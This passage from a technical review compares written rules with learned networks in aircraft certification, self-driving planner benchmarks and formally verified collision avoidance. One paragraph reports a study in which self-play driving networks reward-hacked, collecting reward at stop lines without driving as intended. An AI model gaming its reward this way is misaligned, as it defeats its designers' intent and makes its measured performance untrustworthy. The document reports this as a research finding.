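2. They write requirements for the data, including how completely it must cover that domain and how accurate the labels must be, and check the data against them.
3. They train the network on the ground and record the process, so that an auditor can trace any version back to its data and training run.
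4. They test the result on independent data, disturb the inputs to see how robust it is, and estimate how far its performance could fall in service.
5. They freeze the network, convert it for the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not degraded its behaviour.

Engineers can still trace a requirement to the dataset, then to the training run and the network as a whole, but no further. After an incident, an investigator could find out how many pictures of wet runways the network had learned from, but not which of its weights deal with wet runways.

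The estimate in step 4 is the hardest part. EASA asks for a "generalisation bound", a limit on how much worse the network may perform on new inputs than on those the developers tested. Simple statistics give an idea of what that takes. If a component passes $n$ independent trials without a failure, then with 95% confidence its failure rate is below the $p$ that solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

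The usual target for a major failure, the kind behind level C in large aircraft, is one in 100,000 flight hours. If each hour counts as one trial, 300,000 failure-free hours would support that target. For a catastrophic failure, the target is one in a billion hours, and the developers would need three billion failure-free hours. Both figures assume that the trials resemble service, so distribution shift can make them worthless, which is why the operating domain matters so much in this approach. EASA set the objective before the industry had an agreed way of meeting it. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a two-year project by Airbus Protect and two partners to find practical methods for assessing whether data are representative and how well models generalise and remain robust.

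Under its guidance, EASA will at first accept learned components only below levels A and B, the most critical levels, and only if developers trained them offline by supervised learning, that is, on examples with known right answers. Developers also cannot claim a lower level for a network just because it is part of a larger system, a restriction that matters for hybrid designs.

None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed rules in November 2025, covering AI that assists people or works alongside them. Comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had still not responded to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal is to adapt the general rules to each area of aviation. In June EASA (2026) also released a draft extension of its technical guidance, covering reinforcement learning, operations with no person present,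 and symbolic AI, which includes systems that use explicit rules and logic.

#### The joint standard, ED-324

ED-324, which SAE International will publish as ARP6983, is meant to serve both Europe and North America, but it has not yet been published. The committee first aimed for June 2026 and then for the third quarter. In late October, EUROCAE still listed the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December. An early ballot alone drew about 1,800 comments.

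The draft adds a layer between the requirements for the aircraft system and the existing standards for software and hardware. Developers treat the network and its data processing as one unit, apply a process much like EASA's to it, and then follow DO-178C for the program that runs it. They must also show that the network keeps its performance when moved to the aircraft's computer. The first issue will cover only supervised learning with fixed weights, up to level C, and will leave out information security and human factors. SAE International and EUROCAE say they set the level C limit partly because the technology is new.

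Applied to the methods that car developers use, those limits would permit imitation learning, which is a form of supervised learning. They would exclude reinforcement learning, even though developers use it to improve behaviour in rare and dangerous situations. EUROCAE plans only a gap analysis for reinforcement learning by mid-2027. The level C ceiling would also restrict airliners more than small aircraft. A catastrophic failure in a small private aircraft may call for no more than level C, so the draft could on paper allow a network there that it would exclude from the same job in an airliner.

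#### The American route

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from individual products. Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, asked to use a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, in place of an algorithm that needed more computing power. The FAA approved a document setting out how Collins could show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, say the company chose this function because a mistake would do little harm, as the pilot makes the decision and the software is level D. Level D is also convenient because DO-178C requires neither structural coverage nor tracing of code to detailed requirements at that level. We therefore learn little from the approval about how the FAA would apply those two requirements to a neural network at level C or above.

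The FAA also has doubts about ED-324, which it thinks focuses on the development process and not enough on the network installed in the aircraft. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of that network, such as its expected error, how much a small change in the input alters the output, and whether the data cover every valid input. Measuring these properties seems the better test of a finished product, since a careful process can still produce a bad network. But the results depend on the test data, and judging that data requires the kind of process evidence EASA wants.

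*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a report for the FAA published in June 2026, reviews current verification methods, runtime monitoring and plans for failures in flight. It recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes. The project ended in September 2024, almost a year before EUROCAE opened the ED-324 draft for consultation, so the recommendation is evidence of a gap in the standards at that time but does not take the draft into account.

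A month later Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, tried out an argument for level A. In their hypothetical system, networks use images from three cameras to estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway's centre line and which way it points, and the autopilot straightens it after touchdown. Developers would argue for three properties instead of tracing code. "Intent" means that the specified behaviour is what people need, "correctness" that the system does what the specification describes, and "innocuity" that anything else it does is harmless. Innocuity replaces the search for code without a purpose, and is probably the hardest of the three to support for a network. The FAA funded the exercise but has not adopted it as policy, and nobody has yet supplied the evidence such an argument would need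 for a real aircraft.

#### Cars

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise without a malfunction. The two-second braking rule in *NeuroNCAP*, for example, brakes for a car ahead that is moving at the same speed. The code works as written, so a search for malfunctions would find nothing. Under ISO 21448, this is an insufficiency of the function itself, and developers must look for the situations that trigger it. They sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then try to shrink the hazardous groups through redesign and testing. They can look for unknown hazards only by sampling. The standard applies to written and learned functions alike.

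ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this standard and ISO 26262 to AI components in road vehicles. Developers set safety requirements for the component, use them to derive requirements for its data, and assemble the evidence into an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It has no ceiling like the one in ED-324, so a company can apply it to a learned planner. But it also has no numerical pass mark, so the developer must justify how good the component needs to be. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a provisional document that ISO must later confirm, revise or withdraw.

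### How much of the dominance is about safety

Certification practice only partly supports the other half of premise 1, that rules dominate because people can read them. Regulators have accepted ACAS X, whose table no person could read through, and the FAA agreed on a way to approve Collins's network. Assessors need a link between the software's behaviour and its requirements, and some assurance that it does nothing else. Readable code is the most familiar way to provide both.

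The advantage of written rules in certification partly reflects a real gain in safety. When engineers find a fault in written logic, they can change one condition and use the trace to see which other parts and tests the change affects. Retraining a network can alter its behaviour anywhere in its operating domain, so earlier test results become weak evidence. Engineers can also spot possible unrequested behaviour in written logic by looking for code that the tests never reach, but they can't use coverage this way for a network.

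Tracing only checks software against its requirements, which may themselves be wrong. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a rule-based function called MCAS pushed the nose down when a single sensor wrongly indicated too steep an angle. The software did what its specification called for, and 346 people died in two crashes. An assessor tracing the code back to its requirements would have found that it correctly implemented the faulty one.

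Written rules also dominate partly because of the form of the standards. A single test can reach 100% coverage of a neural network because the measure was designed for code with branches, so the figure is no evidence that the network is dangerous. Some makers of hand-written software struggle with the same standards. EUROCAE reports that many drone companies and start-ups find DO-178C abstract and hard to turn into engineering work, so passing it depends partly on experience with certification. Learned planners spread within a few years on American roads, where no authority had to approve the method in advance. Their spread doesn't show that they are safe, but it suggests that approval rules were holding them back elsewhere.

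For levels C and D, habit and the wording of the standards probably explain most of the preference, because developers can collect enough test evidence about a learned component. At levels A and B the safety argument for caution is much stronger, since no feasible amount of testing can demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours, and learned components have nothing comparable to tracing to make up for that. Nobody tests hand-written code for three billion hours before approving it either, but assessors trust it because aircraft have flown for decades with software developed in this way. A network cannot build up such a record until it is allowed to fly. The FAA's approach is to begin with functions like the altitude adviser, where a wrong recommendation wastes some fuel, and to move to more critical ones as experience grows.

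## Meeting several requirements at once: safety, comfort, progress and traffic law

A car on the road has to meet all its requirements at once, and they often conflict. The vehicle technology company Aptiv gives two everyday examples. If a pedestrian steps out while the car has a green light, the car must give up its right of way. If a double-parked truck blocks a lane with a solid line beside it, the car must either cross the line or wait for the truck to leave.

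Every driving policy resolves conflicts between safety, comfort, progress and traffic law in some way, even if nobody specified how. According to Aksjonov and Kyrki's premises 2 and 3, rule-based methods resolve these conflicts badly and learned methods do better.

### Ranking requirements or weighing them

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by Aptiv, ranked the requirements on its cars. Each "rule" is a formula that scores how badly an outcome violates a requirement, rather than an instruction to the car. A score of zero means full compliance. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the formula might multiply the time spent above the limit by the excess speed. For harm to people, it might be the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so braking lowers the score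 even when the car can no longer avoid a collision. The method does not completely forbid any outcome, because the car has to do something even when all its options are bad.

A rulebook ranks these rules by priority. If it ranks every rule against every other, the planner compares two plans on the highest-ranked rule and prefers the one that violates it less. If the plans tie, the planner compares them on the next rule, and so on. This is called lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, by the first letter, then the second.

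A rulebook can also leave some rules unranked. To pass a parked vehicle, a car might stay in its lane and pass closely, or cross the line to leave more room. If the rulebook does not rank clearance against lane keeping, both plans are acceptable and the manufacturer may choose. When Censi and colleagues tried both rankings on nuTonomy's research car, the planned path stayed in the lane when lane keeping ranked higher and crossed the line when clearance did.

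The main alternative is to give each requirement a weight and add up the violations:

$$J(x) = w_1 r_1(x) + w_2 r_2(x) + \dots + w_n r_n(x)$$

Here $r_i(x)$ is how badly plan $x$ violates requirement $i$, and the planner picks the plan with the lowest $J$. Censi and colleagues allow such sums only among rules of equal rank. For example, they add the penalty for changing lanes close to a junction to the penalty for sharp steering, but never let a reduction in either compensate for a collision.

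Suppose a car is stuck behind a tractor on a two-lane road. In this example, the invented penalties are 1,000 points for a collision, 1 point for each second of delay and 2 points for each unit of discomfort.

| Plan | Chance of collision | Delay | Discomfort | Weighted total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stay behind | 0.1% | 40 s | 0 | 1 + 40 + 0 = 41 |
| Overtake | 2% | 5 s | 3 | 20 + 5 + 6 = 31 |

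The overtake scores better than the alternative under the weighted sum, although it is 20 times as likely to end in a collision. A strict order that puts collisions first rules it out regardless of the delay.

Raising the collision weight $W$ only lengthens the delay needed to make the risky overtake the better plan. Staying behind is the better plan when $0.001W + 40 < 0.02W + 11$, which means $W$ must exceed about 1,526. If the tractor would hold the car up for 80 seconds instead of 40, $W$ must exceed about 3,632.

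Strict ordering has the opposite problem and can make the car too cautious. If a long, clear straight reduced the chance of a collision while overtaking to 0.11%, the car would still stay behind the tractor, where the chance is 0.1%. Taken literally, the same logic would keep the car parked. Engineers can avoid this by counting only violations beyond a threshold. Censi and colleagues do this with clearance, giving a plan a score of zero once it leaves enough room. But someone has to choose the threshold, and that requires a judgement about acceptable risk, much like choosing a weight.

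Driving benchmarks often use a compromise in which a serious safety violation multiplies the whole score by zero. This works like a strict order if the planner knows that a plan will end in a collision, but it offers much less protection when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a successful overtake scores 95 and staying behind scores 85. With the collision chances in the table, the overtake averages $0.98 \times 95 = 93.1$ and staying behind averages $0.999 \times 85 = 84.9$. The overtake would have the higher average until its chance of a collision reached about one in ten. The nuPlan benchmark reduces this problem by also scoring time to collision, which penalizes near misses, but its average can still reward a planner for taking risks that usually end without a collision.

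### Why written rules multiply

If-then rules become complicated because each new requirement can create exceptions to the old ones. "Do not cross a solid line" needs an exception for a blocked lane, and that exception needs another for oncoming traffic. A rule about making way for ambulances may then change both.

According to Censi and colleagues, nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules within a limited operating area, and covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rules for rare cases such as not scaring farm animals. Going from 15 rules to 200 raises the number of pairs that might conflict from $15 \times 14 / 2 = 105$ to 19,900, and some conflicts involve three or more rules.

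Ranking the rules makes conflicts manageable because a single ordered list determines which of any two rules takes priority. Censi and colleagues expected to sort the 200 rules into about a dozen priority groups. Engineers can add a rule at the bottom of the list without reversing any earlier decision, but a rule inserted higher up can overturn decisions that lower-ranked rules previously determined.

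The ranking also reflects ethical judgements. In one planning experiment, two vehicles appeared 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, one in each lane, and the car could not stop in time. When the planner treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle at a lower speed. When the planner ranked collisions that were the car's fault as worse than those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way, at a higher speed. Censi and colleagues argue that priorities about safety and liability should come from public debate and regulation, not from engineers.

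With reinforcement learning, engineers don't have to write the exceptions to each rule, but they still have to choose what to reward and penalise. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving network at Apple with a simulator called GIGAFLOW. The reward covers reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying centred in the lane, and includes penalties for running red lights or stop signs and for harsh acceleration. During training, the simulator draws different weights on these terms for each simulated driver and passes them to the network as inputs, so some drivers are cautious, others are likely to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic.

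After training, engineers can change how the network drives by changing the weights it takes as inputs. A lower weight on red lights makes it more willing to run them, so a person still decides how much a red light matters by setting that weight. This judgement is harder to see in imitation learning, because the network copies the recorded drivers' balance between speed and caution.

### A written planner at the top of nuPlan

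nuPlan's scenarios come from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, and each simulation lasts 15 seconds. Researchers usually compare planners on a selection called Val14, which has 1,118 scenarios of 14 types, such as starting a left turn or waiting for a pedestrian. In the non-reactive version, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. In the reactive version, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controls them, so they brake for the car. Dauner and colleagues warn that non-reactive traffic is too aggressive and reactive traffic too passive.

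nuPlan penalizes at-fault collisions, leaving the road, driving in the wrong direction and failing to make progress, mostly by cutting the score to zero. It does not penalize running a red light, as Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out.

The hand-written planner PDM-Closed, which simulates 15 candidate plans and follows the best, led this benchmark in 2023. It first searches the map for lanes along the route, and it forecasts how other road users will move by assuming that each keeps its present speed and direction. The 15 plans combine five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three paths, one along the centre line and one a metre to either side. The simulation includes the errors the car's controller would make in following each plan.

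When Dauner and colleagues tuned IDM with a single target speed, it drove too aggressively in some scenarios and made too little progress in others. No single setting balanced the requirements in every scenario, so they gave the planner a range of target speeds and let it choose a setting at each moment. The reactive score rose from 77 for plain IDM to 92. It fell to 88 without the choice of speeds, to 89 without the sideways shifts, and to 86 without the forecasts.

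Even plain IDM beat every learned planner that Dauner and colleagues tested in closed loop. The best of those learned planners scored 72 in reactive traffic. A preliminary version of their planner with a learned component won the 2023 nuPlan competition against 24 other teams. The learned component was meant to raise the open-loop score and did not improve the driving, because it adjusted only the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead, which nuPlan's controller ignores.

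### Imitation loses, self-play wins

Later learned planners did better. Diffusion Planner and FlowDrive learn from human driving data to turn random noise into a plausible path. GIGAFLOW's network learned by self-play, which is reinforcement learning in traffic made up of copies of itself. *Mosaic* lists their scores alongside those of the planners with written rules. Its last column gives scores on interPlan, 80 harder scenarios that researchers made by altering nuPlan scenes.

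| Planner | Type | Val14, non-reactive | Val14, reactive | interPlan, reactive |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IDM | rule-based | 75.60 | 77.33 | 31.20 |
| PDM-Closed | rule-based | 92.84 | 92.12 | 41.23 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 89.87 | 82.38 | 24.71 |
| FlowDrive | imitation | 91.21 | 85.37 | 36.96 |
| GIGAFLOW | self-play | – | 93.8 | – |
| Replay of the human drive | – | 93.53 | 80.32 | 14.76 |

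PDM-Closed beats both imitation-trained planners in every column. Its lead is small in non-reactive traffic, where the surrounding cars behave as they did in the recordings, and much larger in reactive traffic. The recorded human drive also scores 13 points lower in reactive traffic, because the driver was responding to cars that now move differently.

GIGAFLOW beats PDM-Closed by 1.7 points without training on nuPlan's maps or recordings. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues simulated 38,400 worlds in parallel, each with up to 150 road users, all controlled by the same network. For each driver, the network received the other road users' positions and speeds but not their destinations or reward weights, so it had to handle both cautious and reckless traffic. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

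A lead of 1.7 points is equivalent to scoring full marks instead of zero on about 19 of the 1,118 scenarios. There may be little left to gain. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined GIGAFLOW's 15 collisions and attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to simulated pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other vehicles running red lights. The team was judging its own system, but scenarios that begin with an object overlapping the car do not test planning.

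In July 2026 a second self-play network improved on this result. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) breaks down how each planner balances the requirements. CaRL is another planner trained by reinforcement learning.

| Planner | Total | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Time to collision | Progress | Comfort | Speed limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PDM-Closed | 92.13 | 97.90 | 93.83 | 90.26 | 94.72 | 99.83 |
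| Diffusion Planner (retrained) | 82.73 | 93.07 | 88.19 | 85.88 | 89.45 | 98.29 |
| CaRL | 90.60 | 97.05 | 92.31 | 91.30 | 88.55 | 99.36 |
| GIGAFLOW | 93.8 | 98.4 | 93.8 | 93.6 | 96.4 | 99.9 |
| TerraZero | 94.19 | 99.02 | 95.62 | 92.91 | 97.94 | 99.27 |

The comparison between TerraZero and PDM-Closed is the best support for the claim that learned methods handle several requirements better than rule-based ones. TerraZero scores higher on collisions, time to collision, progress and comfort, so it did not improve on one of these by giving up another. Its collision score falls short of perfect by less than half as much as PDM-Closed's. PDM-Closed scores slightly higher on keeping to speed limits.

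CaRL shows that reinforcement learning does not guarantee such a result. It makes slightly more progress than PDM-Closed but drives less comfortably and does worse on collisions. Diffusion Planner performs worse than PDM-Closed on every requirement.

#### The advantage of knowing the formula

Because PDM-Closed's internal scoring resembles nuPlan's, part of its score may reflect knowledge of the test rather than good driving.

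Look's 16 hand-written planners help estimate how much this matters. They use textbook methods, and each has its own cost function instead of a copy of nuPlan's formula. The best one samples many smooth paths around the route, discards those that would cause a collision and picks the lowest-cost path from the rest. It scored 90.0 on non-reactive Val14, 2.8 points below PDM-Closed.

The two planners also did well on different sets of scenarios. On Test14-hard, a harder set from nuPlan, Look's planner scored 79.3 in reactive traffic and PDM-Closed scored 75.2. The Test14-hard scenarios were chosen because they were difficult for PDM-Closed, so the comparison favours other planners. Still, a hand-written planner evidently does not need to copy the scoring formula to score well. Look's planners were not wholly independent of the formula, though, because he tuned their weights on 84 training scenarios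 using the official score.

Learned planners can have similar advantages. Wu and colleagues chose TerraZero's input reward weights separately for each benchmark. They also trained it among cars controlled by IDM, the model that controls traffic in the reactive test, and among others that drove much like PDM-Closed. GIGAFLOW trained only against itself, so its result is less affected by this kind of training advantage.

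### Rare situations

A common version of premise 2 is that engineers can write rules for ordinary driving but need learned planners for rare and complicated situations. *SAH-Drive* (Fan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea as the basis for a planner that switches between rule-based and learned planning.

The interPlan scores contradict this for imitation-trained planners. In reactive traffic, PDM-Closed leads Diffusion Planner by about 10 points on Val14 and by more than 16 on interPlan. *ExecDiffuser* (2026), a planner from the same family, scored 38.35 on interPlan, which is higher than Diffusion Planner but still below PDM-Closed's 41.23. Human drivers seldom meet scenes like those in interPlan, so imitation-trained planners have few examples to copy.

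All these scores are low, though, and PDM-Closed fails because it is designed to shift sideways by no more than a metre and never change lanes. In *Mosaic*'s breakdown by scenario type, it scores zero where crashed cars block the road, 9 where it has to overtake a parked vehicle and 18 in construction zones. It scores about 62 where changing lanes would help, whether traffic is light, medium or heavy, presumably because it stays safely in its lane.

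PDM-Closed also does worse than plain IDM when pedestrians cross unexpectedly. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024), which introduced interPlan, explains that the planner looks only two seconds ahead when it compares speeds. In one scenario, it avoided a collision by swerving around the pedestrians at high speed. This would satisfy a rule against collisions, but few people would call it a good balance between safety and progress.

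Wu and colleagues report that TerraZero is the first fully learned planner to lead both Val14 and interPlan. This reverses the earlier result, but the planner's success owes a good deal to human knowledge. Their simulator adds construction zones, groups of crashed cars and jaywalking pedestrians to the training maps, the same kinds of scene that interPlan tests. Engineers had to think of these rare situations in advance, as rule writers do, but did not have to specify how to drive through them.

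*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to use GIGAFLOW's ideas to train a driver for Tartu, Estonia, through self-play. The networks kept to the right lanes and negotiated the test intersections without collisions, but they fell short of GIGAFLOW on standard benchmarks. They ignored stop signs and relied too much on other vehicles to give way. They also found ways to collect reward at traffic-light stop lines without driving as the designers intended. This failure, known as reward hacking, can occur because designers leave gaps in a reward, just as they can omit exceptions from written rules.

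A driving policy trained among copies of itself naturally learns to rely on others to give way. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play networks may diverge from human habits and fail to coordinate safely with people. Testing in nuPlan would reveal little of this, because its reactive traffic is passive and follows the lane centre.

### Traffic signs

A planner can also score well on benchmarks without obeying traffic law. *TrafficSignBench* tests planners on 34 signs in 5,800 simulated scenes, each designed so that the sign changes what the planner should do. For instance, a no-entry sign stands on the shortest route to the destination, but a longer legal route is available. A planner succeeds only if it obeys the sign and reaches the destination.

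| Planner | Ordinary version | With written sign constraints |
|---|---:|---:|
| IDM (rule-based) | 7.2% | 76.9% |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 2.9% | 80.0% |
| PlanT-2 (imitation) | 5.9% | 67.3% |

The ordinary versions, both rule-based and learned, fail almost completely. IDM has no term for a no-entry sign, and neither learned planner can link the sign to an action. The constrained versions keep the original planner but override it near a sign, for example by braking before a stop line. This override raised all three scores by more than 60 points.

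A network can also learn to follow traffic signs. PlanT-2 reached a success rate of 72.3% after it was given the type of sign as an input and trained further on successful drives by the constrained planners. Written constraints achieved 67.3% with the same planner. Hiding the type of sign reduced success on a sample of the scenes from 72.8% to 15.4%, so the network was using that input. But the constrained planners followed written rules, so engineers still had to specify what each sign required.

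Most of the retrained network's remaining failures had little to do with the law. It violated the sign in 3.4% of runs, and in 24.7% it obeyed the sign but never reached its destination. The benchmark counts both violations and failures to arrive because a planner can avoid breaking many rules by getting stuck. The usual driving score would not have revealed the problem with signs, as its correlation with success across nine planners was slightly negative (−0.20).

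These tests assume that the car has recognised the sign correctly, and each scene centres on one rule. They show that a planner can meet a requirement only if its rules, reward or training examples include that requirement. They do not test the harder case in premise 2, where several legal requirements conflict.

### Driving from camera images

nuPlan and interPlan give planners a list of objects, whereas a real car has to work from sensor data. No written planner in these comparisons starts from pixels, so researchers must either supply it with a list or let it use a network's perception.

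Results on NAVSIM, a benchmark for systems that plan from sensor data, favour learned planners. According to *CLOVER* (2026), its learned planner scored 94.5, close to the human driver's 94.8, while the rule-based PDM-Closed scored 89.1. PDM-Closed made more progress than the human (99.9 against 87.5) but did worse on avoiding collisions (94.6 against 100), so it balanced the two less well on this test. In October, *PlanWAM* (2026) reported 90.9 on a newer version of the test, 0.6 points above the human driver. Scoring above a human on NAVSIM is weak evidence of driving better than one, because other road users in the test do not react to the car and a planner's errors do not affect the situations it faces later.

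Look tested his 16 written planners in closed loop in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real drives as realistic camera images and adds other cars. Each planner replaced UniAD's learned one and used the same imperfect detections and forecasts, with no detailed map. He did not tune the planners for HUGSIM.

Nine of the 16 written planners scored higher than UniAD's planner, and seven scored lower. The best of the 16 searches for a path that the car can physically drive, then optimises its steering and speed. It raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8. Look averaged the differences between the two planners in each scenario and found a gain of 9.7 points, with a standard error of 1.4. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the best written planner completed the route with the same perception, so the fault was not always in what the network had detected.

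The gain depended on the situation. The score rose from 26.6 to 45.4 with stationary cars and from 12.5 to 30.3 with oncoming cars, because the written planner steered around obstacles and checked each plan against the forecasts. There was no gain when other cars steered straight at the vehicle. UniAD's planner sometimes escaped them by accelerating, while the slower written planner was more likely to be hit.

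All 16 written planners had fewer collisions per step driven than UniAD's planner, but only the best two also completed more of the route. The other 14 drove more slowly and got less far, giving up progress for safety. Premise 2 describes these planners quite well, although their difficulty came from cost terms and settings rather than tangled if-then rules.

UniAD is also an old baseline by the field's standards. A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same 436 scenarios, three points above the best written planner, although that planner did better in the second-hardest of the four scenario groups (34.8 against 30.6). Some learned models have scored higher on other versions of HUGSIM, but Look treats those results as only indicative because the scenarios and scoring differ.

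Self-play can also train networks that drive from camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained a network on simulated images without human driving data, then adapted its perception to real images. In June it reported the best HUGSIM result to date. On a different version of the simulator, Look lists the network at 40.0, roughly level with his best hand-written planner.

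### How far the premise holds

Premise 2 does not hold for all rule-based methods. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed measures each requirement separately and chooses among many plans, and for about two years it balanced the requirements better than the learned planners on nuPlan. The premise is plausible for rules that prescribe an action for each situation, because every new requirement can add exceptions to the existing rules.

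Whether learned methods cope better with several requirements at once depends on how developers train them. The nuPlan and interPlan results are evidence against this for methods trained by imitation. Methods trained by self-play probably do cope better, at least in simulators that supply accurate perception, though they lead PDM-Closed by only about two points on ordinary driving. When planners work from camera images, the best learned ones are somewhat ahead, but a good hand-written planner still beats several learned ones.

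People chose the objectives for both PDM-Closed and the self-play networks, so the two have more in common than the argument suggests. They differ mainly in how they pursue those objectives. PDM-Closed tries 15 plans and looks four seconds ahead. GIGAFLOW's network learned from the long-term results of its actions over a trillion simulated steps, and in one test it changed its route because of an obstruction 156 metres away. Reinforcement learning seems better at finding behaviour that satisfies a given set of weights, but it does not help anyone choose the weights.

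Written methods also keep a clear advantage in making that choice. Engineers can give a planner like nuTonomy's a ranking in which no amount of saved time justifies a higher risk of collision. The rewards used for GIGAFLOW and TerraZero add safety and progress together, so both networks learned from sums like the one that led to overtaking the tractor. Their low collision rates show that the weights worked well in the tested scenarios, but not that the networks would avoid a risky manoeuvre however long the delay.

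## What can be proved: aircraft collision avoidance as rules, as a table and as a neural network

A proof can show that a policy never makes a dangerous choice in any situation within a stated range, provided that someone can define "dangerous" exactly and describe how the vehicles move. A benchmark score cannot show this, because a benchmark only samples situations. Aircraft collision avoidance suits proof unusually well because the requirement is short and a handful of numbers describe the situation. Engineers have also built the decision logic as hand-designed rules, as a computed table and as a set of neural networks.

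### One task in three forms

The designers of TCAS, who began work in the late 1970s, based it on the geometry of flight paths. The system extends the present paths of the two aircraft, estimates the time until they are closest, and alerts the pilot when that time falls below a threshold. It then compares a climb with a descent and generally advises the one that gives more vertical separation.

ACAS X replaces this geometric logic with its precomputed table of scores. The version for airliners uses two sub-tables in succession, as Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) explain in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. One, with 698,819 points, covers the horizontal geometry. The other, with 38,053,125 points, covers altitudes, climb rates and the previous advice. An encounter rarely falls exactly on a grid point, so the equipment interpolates by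 taking a weighted average of the scores at the surrounding points, then gives the advice with the best score.

ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft, advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its table was too large for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the scores in about a thousandth of the space. The early prototype had 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its direction, its heading and both aircraft's speeds. Six layers of 50 units turn these into scores for five options: do nothing, or turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

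All three systems are meant to prevent a near mid-air collision, which the industry defines as two aircraft coming within 500 feet (152 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically of each other.

### Proving which advice is safe

Nobody can prove that ACAS X always prevents a near collision, because no advice helps two aircraft that are already head-on and too close to manoeuvre. Jeannin and colleagues instead asked in which situations a given piece of advice is certain to work if the pilot follows it. They called those situations the safe region for that advice.

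Suppose that two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, and one pilot receives the advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, which is 25 feet per second. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more, so $a = 8.05$ feet per second squared. A pilot who does the minimum gains this much height after $t$ seconds:

$$h(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 \ \text{ for the first 3.1 seconds}, \qquad h(t) \approx 25t - 39 \ \text{ after that}$$

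The aircraft is 100 feet higher after about 5.6 seconds. If the intruder takes longer than that to come within 500 feet horizontally, the advice is safe, because every other way of following it keeps the aircraft at or above this minimum path.

Pilots also need time to react. If the pilot takes three seconds and, in the worst case, the aircraft accelerates downwards at a third of gravity during that time, the same climb takes about 17 seconds to gain the 100 feet. The safe region therefore depends heavily on what engineers assume about pilots. Jeannin and colleagues kept the delay and the accelerations as symbols in their formulas, so that others could insert different values without repeating the proof.

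They proved the regions correct in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix separate decisions with continuous motion. The theorem has the following form. If the aircraft start in the safe region for the current advice, and every later piece of advice is also safe at the moment the equipment gives it, then at all times

$$|r| > 500 \ \text{ feet} \quad\text{or}\quad |h| > 100 \ \text{ feet}$$

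where $r$ is the horizontal distance and $h$ the vertical one. The advice may change any number of times, and the pilot may fly in any way that complies with it.

Because the theorem does not refer to the ACAS X table, engineers can use the same regions to check a new version of the table, the rules of TCAS or a neural network.

### Checking 648 billion situations

Once the regions had been proved safe, judging a piece of advice took only some arithmetic. A computer looked up the advice at each of 648,591,384,375 grid points and checked whether the situation lay in the safe region for that advice. The grid pairs 698,819 horizontal situations with 928,125 combinations of altitude difference, climb rates and previous advice.

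Assuming a three-second delay, Jeannin and colleagues classed 97.7% of the points as "safe or unresolvable". At an unresolvable point, no available advice is provably safe. The other 2.3%, about 15.2 billion points, were counterexamples, where the table's advice could lead to a near collision although some other advice would have been provably safe.

The figure of 97.7% is not the share of advice that is safe. A longer account, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), counted counterexamples and unresolvable points separately for the roughly 196 billion points at which no advice was yet in force. Under comparable assumptions about the pilot, about 15 billion were counterexamples and 11.6 billion were unresolvable, leaving about 86% provably safe. None of these percentages is the chance of a collision in flight, because the designers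 packed the grid points more closely where encounters are dangerous, and the count weights rare and common situations equally.

In one counterexample, the pilot's own aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. It is 4,000 feet away horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. Without any advice, the two aircraft pass through the same altitude after 12 seconds, when they are still 1,840 feet apart horizontally. The table advises "do not climb", which creates a near collision. A pilot who obeys at once levels off about 155 feet higher, and the intruder descends to that altitude about 21 seconds after the start, when the aircraft are only 240 feet apart horizontally. The main cause was a poor estimate of horizontal timing in the table, which the developers began to correct. They had also found this behaviour independently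 through simulation.

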